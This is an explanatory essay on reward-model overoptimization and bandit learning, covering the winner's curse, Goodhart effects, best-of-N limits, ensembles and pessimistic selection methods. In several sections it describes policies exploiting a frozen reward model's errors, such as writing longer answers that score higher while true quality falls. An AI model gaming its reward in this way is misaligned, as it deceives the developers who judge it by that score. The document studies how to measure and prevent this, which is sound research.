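Designers often can't tell in advance whether they have such a problem. Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily and checks whether each option is getting enough varied data. If one isn't, it switches to an algorithm that explores. In two simulations with a constant term, the greedy learner did very badly on average. Greedy-First had the lowest regret in both, though it switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one and 139 of 1,000 in the other. Most greedy runs had been fine, but the failures had enough regret to make the average bad.

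Results on real data are mixed. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 data sets. In their own tests on four medical data sets, the greedy algorithm got stuck on one, a set of fetal heart rate recordings. On another, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it had the lowest regret even though it never gave any patient the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, so getting all of them wrong added little to the total regret. With more patients, the algorithms that explored would eventually have overtaken it, and it would have done poorly if mistakes about high-dose patients had counted for more.

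## What happens when the scoring model never receives new ground truth

The learner whose reward is the stored estimate gets 0.9 from B every time, so it always picks B. After 10,000 rounds it has recorded 9,000 units, although B really yielded about 5,000 and C would have yielded 8,000. The regret is 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 units, the most any learner can lose in this example.

Optimism makes no difference here. B and C each have ten stored trials, so they get the same bonus, and B's index stays 0.5 above C's however large the bonus grows. A's index never exceeds about 0.74. The optimist therefore also picks B 10,000 times and loses 3,000 units.

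The optimistic learner could instead count every returned score as a new trial. B's interval would then narrow around 0.9, and the learner would try C about fifty times. Each trial would return C's stored 0.4, so no test could disprove the estimates.

### The winner's curse

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, which is often called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example (quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser gets 0.85 less than expected on average. The shortfall is smaller when the true values are further apart, and this result still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some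 of their figures in 2007.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a language model writes many candidate responses and a reward model picks one. Suppose that the candidates' true values $V$ follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that the reward model adds an independent error $X$ with the same distribution. A candidate's score is $S = V + X$. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is value:

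$$\text{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}\, s = \frac{s}{2}.$$

On average, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.58 but is worth about 2.29. A perfect judge would have picked one worth 3.24. The best-scoring of a million candidates scores about 6.88 and is worth about 3.44.

Searching harder against the frozen proxy increases the disappointment from 2.29 to 3.44, but it also raises the true value. A frozen proxy with errors like these predicts twice the value actually obtained.

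Halving every score would make the expectations right but leave the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate would win. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which similarly pulls estimates towards a common average. The ranking can change if less reliable estimates shrink more, but this doesn't put A ahead of B in the three-option example. If the learner starts by treating all rates as equally likely, B's estimate shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.83, still well above A's 0.6.

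### What makes the true value fall

Overoptimization means that the proxy score keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls. Errors in the proxy don't always make the true value fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy whose scores are all off by the same constant. It still ranks the responses perfectly, so picking the best of more candidates can't reduce the true value. Whether the true value falls depends on how the errors are distributed over the responses that optimization favors.

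One possible cause is rare but enormous errors. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000, regardless of quality, triggers a fault in the reward model that adds a random amount between a thousand and a billion to its score. Once the pool contains any such candidates, one of them gets the highest score, and its true value is 0 on average.

| Candidates | Winner's true value, normal errors only | Winner's true value, with rare faults |
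|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

With a hundred candidates, the fault is almost invisible. With a million, the whole search achieves no more than picking a response at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in both columns. If error and value are independent, and the error has a much heavier tail than the value (extreme errors are much more common than extreme values), the expected value of responses above a score threshold returns to the average over all responses as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the possible values have no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

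The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy, doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. If a response scores ten million, a policy can raise its average score by 10 by giving that response one time in a million. It can behave exactly like the starting policy the rest of the time, so the divergence is tiny. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policies reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true values have light tails, these policies gain almost no true value.

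Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on strings of random tokens. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But the theorems that guarantee that true value rises also require errors to be independent of value, and they think real reward models probably violate this condition.

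Some errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, so they are largest for the responses the policy is learning to write. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favor length. The policy then learns to write answers longer than any the labelers saw. Beyond some point, the extra length stops helping, but the score keeps rising.

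### Measuring the fall with a model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so the founding experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a model instead. The researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as ground truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

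They then froze each proxy and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against it in two ways. One was best-of-N, which draws N responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The gold model scored the results but gave the optimizer no feedback.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score set to 0, these formulas fitted the results:

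$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. (The second formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.)

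In best-of-N, $d$ grows slowly with $N$ because the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. It is about 2.4 with 1,000 candidates and about 3.2 with 60,000, where $d$ is the square root of that divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results up to 60,000 well.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A frozen proxy's limits therefore depend on how many different ground-truth labels it was trained on.

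Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, didn't overoptimize more. It gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so it worked much like ending training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

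Gao and colleagues use the winner's curse to interpret $\alpha$. Independent normal errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. But such errors could never make the gold score fall, so the researchers attribute $\beta$ mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training data. This reading of the curves is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the two causes separately.

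One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of a hundred, it was a response about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The pothole's gold score was higher than the sponge's, which shows that single prompts don't always follow the smooth average curve and that the gold model doesn't score riddles reliably either.

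The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from its gold model, but not how far the gold model's labels depart from human intentions. Gao and colleagues call this the study's main limitation. They also note that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make the synthetic setting unlike real training.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall has since appeared in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Freezing the preference data is evidently enough to cause the problem.

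*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a response should meet. In a medical task, the gold score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a science task, the gold score fell more steeply, dropping 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, when training runs go wrong, the training reward usually keeps climbing while evaluations on other tasks peak and then decline.

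But the shape isn't universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and others of methods that select among finished responses. Depending on the proxy, the true value can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score across all values of N.

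This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. In several settings, $\ln M$ without the square root fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

The theory behind the formula is close to the winner's curse calculation. Suppose that the true values of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A proxy fitted to $M$ comparisons has information about at most $2M$ responses, and even the best of these is only so good. A policy that can move no further than a KL divergence of $K$ faces a second limit. If every response is a possible answer to every prompt, the gain over the starting policy is at most

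$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2M)\}}.$$

The limit from the data is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and about 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let $K$ grow only about as fast as $\ln M$, because a policy that moves further has no more information to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Their theory assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance, and they leave for future work the case where earlier results guide new comparisons.

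### How many candidates are too many

These experiments show that overoptimization can happen, but they don't give a guarantee for a particular N. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derive a guarantee for best-of-N, along with its limits. They measure the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ as the root mean squared difference between its scores and the true rewards on ordinary responses from the starting policy.

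Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, choosing among many candidates can cause a much larger loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model is exactly right except on 1% of responses, which it overrates by 0.1. Its $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01. But with 100 candidates there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and if an overrated response wins, the loss can be up to 0.1. In general, best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as it was under the starting policy, which limits the expected loss from errors to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$.

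A larger N also has an advantage, since it makes finding a good response more likely. How much this helps depends on coverage, which here means how well the starting policy represents the responses of some better policy $\pi^*$ that serves as the standard of comparison. Huang and colleagues measure it by

$$C = \text{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A low $C$ means good coverage. Leaving out constant factors, and provided that N is at least about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

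$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term shrinks with N and the second grows. Balancing them gives an N of about $(C\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ and a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms. No method could guarantee a loss below about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}/4$, so even the ideal N can leave best-of-N well short of what is possible. (Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches that limit up to a constant factor.)

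A well-chosen N is enough under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which limits the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ and not just its average. If that largest value is $C_\infty$, setting N to about $C_\infty \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ reduces the loss to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\infty \ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. For example, suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses are excellent and $\pi^*$ draws only from these, in the same proportions. The ratio is then 100 for every excellent response. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, N is about 460 and the loss is about 0.21, again ignoring constants. With 10,000 candidates, the error term alone reaches 1, the whole range of the rewards, so the guarantee no longer rules out any loss.

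Uniform coverage is a strong assumption for a language model, because $C_\infty$ is very large if $\pi^*$ strongly favors even one response that the starting policy almost never produces. $C$ may still be moderate in that case.

Huang and colleagues also prove that for any sufficiently large N, there is a problem with good average coverage in which best-of-N loses about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that every reward model fails at large N. But when they ran best-of-N with an open reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew.

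Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to how best-of-N has been evaluated. Because people usually compare responses in pairs, they judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the starting policy. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it puts two ordinary responses in the wrong order. A few rare responses with extreme rewards can dominate an average but hardly affect a win rate. Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Performance still declines at large N, because the error term in their guarantee also grows with N.

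Both guarantees require a well-chosen N, and the right choice depends on the reward model's error and on the coverage. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible in practice to know where overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt. The proxy score rises both before and after the true reward peaks, so it can't be used to find the peak. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a gold model to score the selected responses.

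## Pessimism as a substitute for new feedback

A learner with frozen estimates can't detect which are wrong, but it may have a record of which rest on little evidence. In the three-option example, A's estimate comes from 1,000 trials and the other two come from ten each. An optimistic learner adds a bonus to rarely tried options, which makes sense only if real rewards can correct it. Without them, the bonus makes the learner more likely to pick an overrated option and stay with it. A pessimistic learner therefore subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes the penalty in its method as the exploration bonus with the sign flipped.

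### Why good data on the best option are enough

Suppose that the true rate of every option $a$ lies within $b(a)$ of its estimate $\hat r(a)$, and that the learner picks the option $p$ with the highest lower limit, $\hat r(a) - b(a)$. We can then bound the loss per round in three steps.

1. The true rate of $p$ is at least its lower limit.
2. That lower limit is at least as high as the lower limit of the best option $a^*$, because the learner picked $p$.
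3. The lower limit of $a^*$ is at most $2b(a^*)$ below its true rate, because the estimate can be too low by $b(a^*)$ and the learner then subtracts $b(a^*)$ again.

In symbols,

$$r^* - r(p) \le r^* - [\hat r(p) - b(p)] \le r^* - [\hat r(a^*) - b(a^*)] \le 2b(a^*).$$

The pessimistic learner loses at most the full width of the best option's interval. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give this proof in a footnote and believe the result was already folklore. The argument for UCB1 is similar, but UCB1's loss depends on the interval of the option it chooses, which narrows with each choice, whereas the pessimist's loss depends on the best option's interval, which stays as wide as the data left it. But the pessimist's bound doesn't depend on the other options' intervals, however little the learner knows about those options.

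For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval with a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$ after $n$ trials.

| Option | Estimate | Half-width | Lower limit | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0.8 |

The pessimist picks A in all 10,000 rounds and loses 2,000 units. That is 1,000 fewer than the frozen learners that pick B, and about the same as the greedy learner that gets real rewards but also never returns to C. If C's record had been 32 trials averaging 0.8, its lower limit would have been just above A's, and the pessimist would have chosen C without any further data on B.

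The bound for C is 0.86 per round, which is almost useless. But the same argument works for any option, not just the best one, and shows that the loss is at most the option's gap to the best option plus the width of its interval. For A this is about 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29, so a well-measured option that is nearly the best gives a useful guarantee.

### Overrating costs more than underrating

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, separate the damage from the two kinds of error. If a learner picks the option with the highest score $s(a)$, its loss is at most

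$$\min_a \big( [r^* - r(a)] + [r(a) - s(a)] \big) + \max_a \big( s(a) - r(a) \big).$$

The minimum is small if the scores leave at least one good option not much underrated, but the maximum is small only if they don't overrate any option much. A single large overestimate can therefore ruin the result, while underestimates are harmless as long as one good option isn't among those underrated.

With the raw estimates as scores, the minimum is −0.1 and the maximum is 0.4, both from B. They add up to 0.3, which is exactly what the learner loses per round by picking B. With the lower limits as scores, the minimum rises to 0.24 and the maximum falls to −0.03, so the bound is 0.21, while the actual loss is 0.2.

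Buckman and colleagues argue that the bad case is usual in practice. Most tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. A learner that takes its estimates at face value will probably overrate some of these policies and pick one of them, which will probably be bad. Penalizing uncertainty reduces this risk, though a full penalty isn't always best, because it also makes the learner reject more good policies.

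A cruder form of pessimism penalizes a policy for differing from the one that collected the data. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to using a trivial uncertainty estimate, which rates every departure as highly uncertain however much data there are. Such a learner may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data. The KL penalty in RLHF works similarly, since it penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

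### Learning from logs

Websites often log each situation, the choice made, the reward and the probability with which the old policy made that choice. To estimate how a new policy would have done, an analyst can multiply each reward by the new policy's probability of making the same choice, divide by the old policy's probability, and average the results. The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy.

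For example, suppose the old policy had a 99% chance of picking A in each round and a 1% chance of picking B. Over 1,000 rounds, it picked A 990 times and got a yes 60% of the time, and it picked B ten times and got nine yeses. The estimated value of always picking B counts each of those nine yeses 100 times, because the old policy had a 1% chance of picking B. That estimate is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.30. The estimate for always picking A is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.02.

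Counterfactual risk minimization, which Swaminathan and Joachims proposed in 2015, compares policies after subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each policy's estimate. Subtracting two standard errors leaves about 0.30 for B and 0.57 for A, so the learner picks A. Xiao and colleagues list this work among the pessimistic methods. The method requires the old policy's probabilities, and it can't evaluate choices that the old policy never made.

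Offline reinforcement learning extends the problem to sequences of decisions, where each action affects what the learner can do next. A data set may contain a few lucky runs along a path that few other runs took. The learner may then choose that path because the same lucky data inflated its estimated value. Jin and colleagues call this link between the choice and the error a "spurious correlation". It is another case of the winner's curse, and longer sequences make it worse because a fixed data set is less likely to cover every situation and action well.

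Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts with the last decision and works backwards. At each step it estimates an action's immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest result. If the penalties really do cover the estimation errors, the total loss over $H$ steps is at most

$$2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

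where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the situation and action at step $h$, and the average is over the sequences that the best policy $\pi^*$ would produce. As in the bandit problem, uncertainty about other paths doesn't matter. The data can come from any way of choosing actions, as long as they come from the same environment. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method has a much better worst-case guarantee, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

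Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, replace this with a bound that adapts to the individual problem. Up to logarithms and smaller terms, the loss after $n$ recorded sequences is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d^*_h(s,a) \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_h(s,a)}{n\, d^\mu_h(s,a)}}.$$

Here $d^*_h$ and $d^\mu_h$ are the probabilities that the best policy and the data-collecting policy reach situation $s$ and take action $a$ at step $h$, and $\text{Var}_h$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The data-collecting policy needs some chance of doing whatever one optimal policy does, but it doesn't need to cover anything else. If outcomes are fully predictable, the term containing $\text{Var}_h$ is zero and the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ rather than the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

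### Is pessimism really the best rule?

Xiao and colleagues dispute the claim that theory singles out pessimism. They study rules that pick the option with the highest $\hat r(a) + \alpha/\sqrt{n_a}$, which is optimistic if $\alpha$ is positive, greedy if it is zero and pessimistic if it is negative. For a fixed number of trials per option, they prove that every such rule with a moderate $\alpha$ has optimal worst-case performance up to a logarithmic factor. No rule can do much better in the worst case, because the best option might be the one with the fewest trials.

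The rules perform differently on individual problems. Pessimism does well if the data include many trials of some good option. Optimism does well if the data include many trials of all the options that are worse than some good one, because any option that still looks promising is then probably good. Suppose B had been tried a thousand times and its estimate had fallen to 0.5. With 95% intervals, the upper limits would be 0.64 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.83 for C. An optimist would pick C in every round and lose nothing, even without new rewards, while the pessimist would still pick A.

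Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable result on every problem. Yin and Wang's per-problem limit doesn't contradict this, because it also considers a method's performance on similar problems. Pessimism stands out only under a weighted standard, which divides the loss by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when the learner already knows which option is best. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. The weighting favors pessimism by design, since losses count most when the data on the best option are good.

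A more practical argument for pessimism applies when there are many options. Xiao and colleagues consider problems with $k$ options, in which a random subset has unlimited trials and the rest have one each. The pessimistic rule has a better guarantee than the optimistic one with a probability of at least $1 - 1/k$, or 99% for a hundred options. In their simulations, pessimism also did best on nearly 100% of problems as the number of options grew. With two options, optimism and pessimism each did best about half the time.

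Language models can choose from an extremely large number of responses. A set of human comparisons may well include some good responses to a type of prompt, but it can't include all the bad ones, so the condition for pessimism is plausible while the condition for optimism can't realistically be met.

### Lower limits for responses

A reward model returns a score without a trial count, but developers can estimate its uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and groups of five proxies. They tried using the lowest of the five scores, and also the average minus a multiple of the variance. In half of their tests, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

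With best-of-N and up to 12,500 candidates, neither method overoptimized, with or without flipped labels. With clean labels, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and with flipped labels it was up to about 75% higher. A plain average of the five scores did overoptimize with flipped labels. It isn't pessimistic, since one member's large error can raise it.

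With PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

InferenceTimePessimism, the method from Huang and colleagues that attains the best possible guarantee for a given reward model, needs only one model. It limits how much more likely any response can become. Instead of returning the candidate with the highest score, it aims to return response $y$ with probability

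$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y) \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method draws candidates to estimate $\lambda$, then goes through candidates one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

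Suppose one response in a thousand scores 1, all the others score 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.4, and the probability of the high-scoring response rises about sixfold, to 0.6%. Best-of-N with a large N would almost certainly return that response. InferenceTimePessimism almost never does, whether the high score is a mistake or the response really is excellent.

The rule is pessimistic because the reward model's average error on a policy's responses can reach about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error on ordinary responses and $C$ measures how much the policy concentrates on responses that were rare under $\pi_0$. The policy $\pi$ is exactly the one that maximizes the average score minus a penalty proportional to $C - 1$. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows.

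Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidates. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks and reward models weren't statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because answers to their tasks are simply right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well as possible in such cases.

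Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative and penalize individual responses instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It predicts them badly on unusual responses, so its error measures novelty. Robotics and game-playing researchers have used such errors as a bonus for exploring new situations, but Yu and colleagues subtract them from the reward model's score.

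They generated up to 512 candidates per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the network only on GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each entry gives the peak accuracy in percent over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Novelty penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
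| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement on GSM8K, but this compares the combined method's peak with the reward model's result at 512 candidates. With 512 candidates for both, the improvement is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%. On the two harder tests, the penalty did better alone than with the reward model. Part of the benefit therefore comes from choosing typical responses, which are more likely to have the required format. In one example, a wrong answer in the wrong format had the highest reward-model score of a thousand candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

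Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization, the training loop from the opening section that keeps adding new comparisons, also has an offline version. Both versions fit the reward model to the comparisons while including a term for the value that the best policy could achieve according to that model. This term has opposite signs in the two versions. The online version favors reward models that give the best policy a higher value, because the oracle will soon judge the responses those models rate highly, while the offline version favors models that give it a lower value.

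### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The proof for pessimism assumed that the intervals contain the true rates. In the three-option example, 75% intervals would have a half-width of about 0.32 for B and 0.03 for A. B's lower limit would be 0.58 and A's 0.57, so the pessimistic learner would pick B in every round and lose 3,000 units, as much as a learner that ignored uncertainty. B's true rate of 0.5 would lie below its interval, and no later reward would reveal the mistake.

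An ensemble can fail in the same way if its members share errors. Coste and colleagues note that taking the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. Suppose that each of five reward models overrates one response in ten. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same response one time in 100,000, and a pool of 12,500 candidates probably contains no such response. If they all make the same errors, the pool contains about 1,250 such responses.

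The five models in the experiment shared the same training data and pretrained base, and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the layer that produces the score. The best-of-N results show that this variation is enough to reveal some errors. But the overoptimization that remained with PPO suggests that all five models overrated some of the responses the policy learned to write. If the preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer, for example, all five models can learn to score length highly, and they will then agree in overrating a long, bad answer.

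Measures of novelty miss a different kind of error, because a familiar response can still have the wrong score. A better predictor also does not necessarily give a better penalty. In Yu and colleagues' tests, larger networks reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but were worse at selecting answers, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty was too weak to cancel the reward model's errors, and adding the reward model's score halved the accuracy at 512 candidates.

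A stronger penalty might have helped there, but the frozen proxy doesn't provide the information needed to choose the penalty's strength. The best $\beta$ for InferenceTimePessimism, like the best N for best-of-N, depends on the reward model's error and the coverage. Huang and colleagues reported results for the $\beta$ that worked best, and they needed questions with known answers to find it. Yu and colleagues also expect the best strength to vary by task, with less reliable reward models needing a larger penalty, so a developer who moves to a new task needs some ground truth to measure the reward model's reliability there.

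## How many rounds of fresh feedback are needed

A policy trained against a frozen proxy gets no new ground truth, while UCB1 gets some after every choice. Many real systems fall in between. A drug trial, for example, treats a whole group of patients before anyone looks at the results. This is a batched bandit problem, in which the learner divides its $T$ rounds into $M$ batches and can use new rewards only when a batch ends. With $M = T$ this is the ordinary bandit problem. With $M = 1$ the learner commits to all its choices in advance, and "no learning can happen" (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020, *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*). Optimizing against a frozen proxy resembles the $M = 1$ case, except that the learner starts with some old data.

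A single update can greatly reduce a learner's loss. Suppose a learner in the three-option example ignores the stored estimates, tries each option 100 times, and then picks the one with the highest average for the remaining 9,700 rounds. It loses 50 units during the tests and then has about a 999 in 1,000 chance of picking C. Its total loss averages about 52 units, compared with about 2,003 for the greedy learner, which updated after every round.

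A hundred trials are enough here because the options' true rates are far apart. If C's true rate were 0.65, the learner would wrongly settle on A nearly a quarter of the time, and this would lose about 11,600 units on average over a million rounds. More trials would reduce that risk but would be wasteful if the gaps were large. The learner doesn't know the gaps when it chooses the length of its first batch, but later updates let it correct for a poor choice.

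### What each extra batch buys

*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) worked out the lowest possible worst-case regret for two options, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options. The learners in both papers use successive elimination. In every batch except the last, the learner tries all remaining options equally often. When the batch ends, it drops any option whose average is below the highest average by more than a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate. In the last batch, it plays only the remaining option with the highest average, because it has no later batch in which to use what further tests would reveal.

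The regret follows from a short calculation, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of options. The first batch ends at round $t_1$ and can lose at most $t_1$. An option that survives until round $t_m$ is probably within about $1/\sqrt{t_m}$ of the best, or the learner would have dropped it. The next batch can therefore lose about $t_{m+1}/\sqrt{t_m}$. The best schedule makes all these losses equal to the same number $a$, so

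$$t_1 = a, \qquad t_{m+1} = a\sqrt{t_m}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad t_M = a^{\,2 - 2^{1-M}}.$$

The last batch ends at round $T$, which gives $a = T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$. For a million rounds, this works out as follows.

| Batches | Exponent of $T$ | Worst-case regret | Rounds at which the learner updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | never |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 | 2,700 and 139,000 |
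| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 1,000 | after every round |

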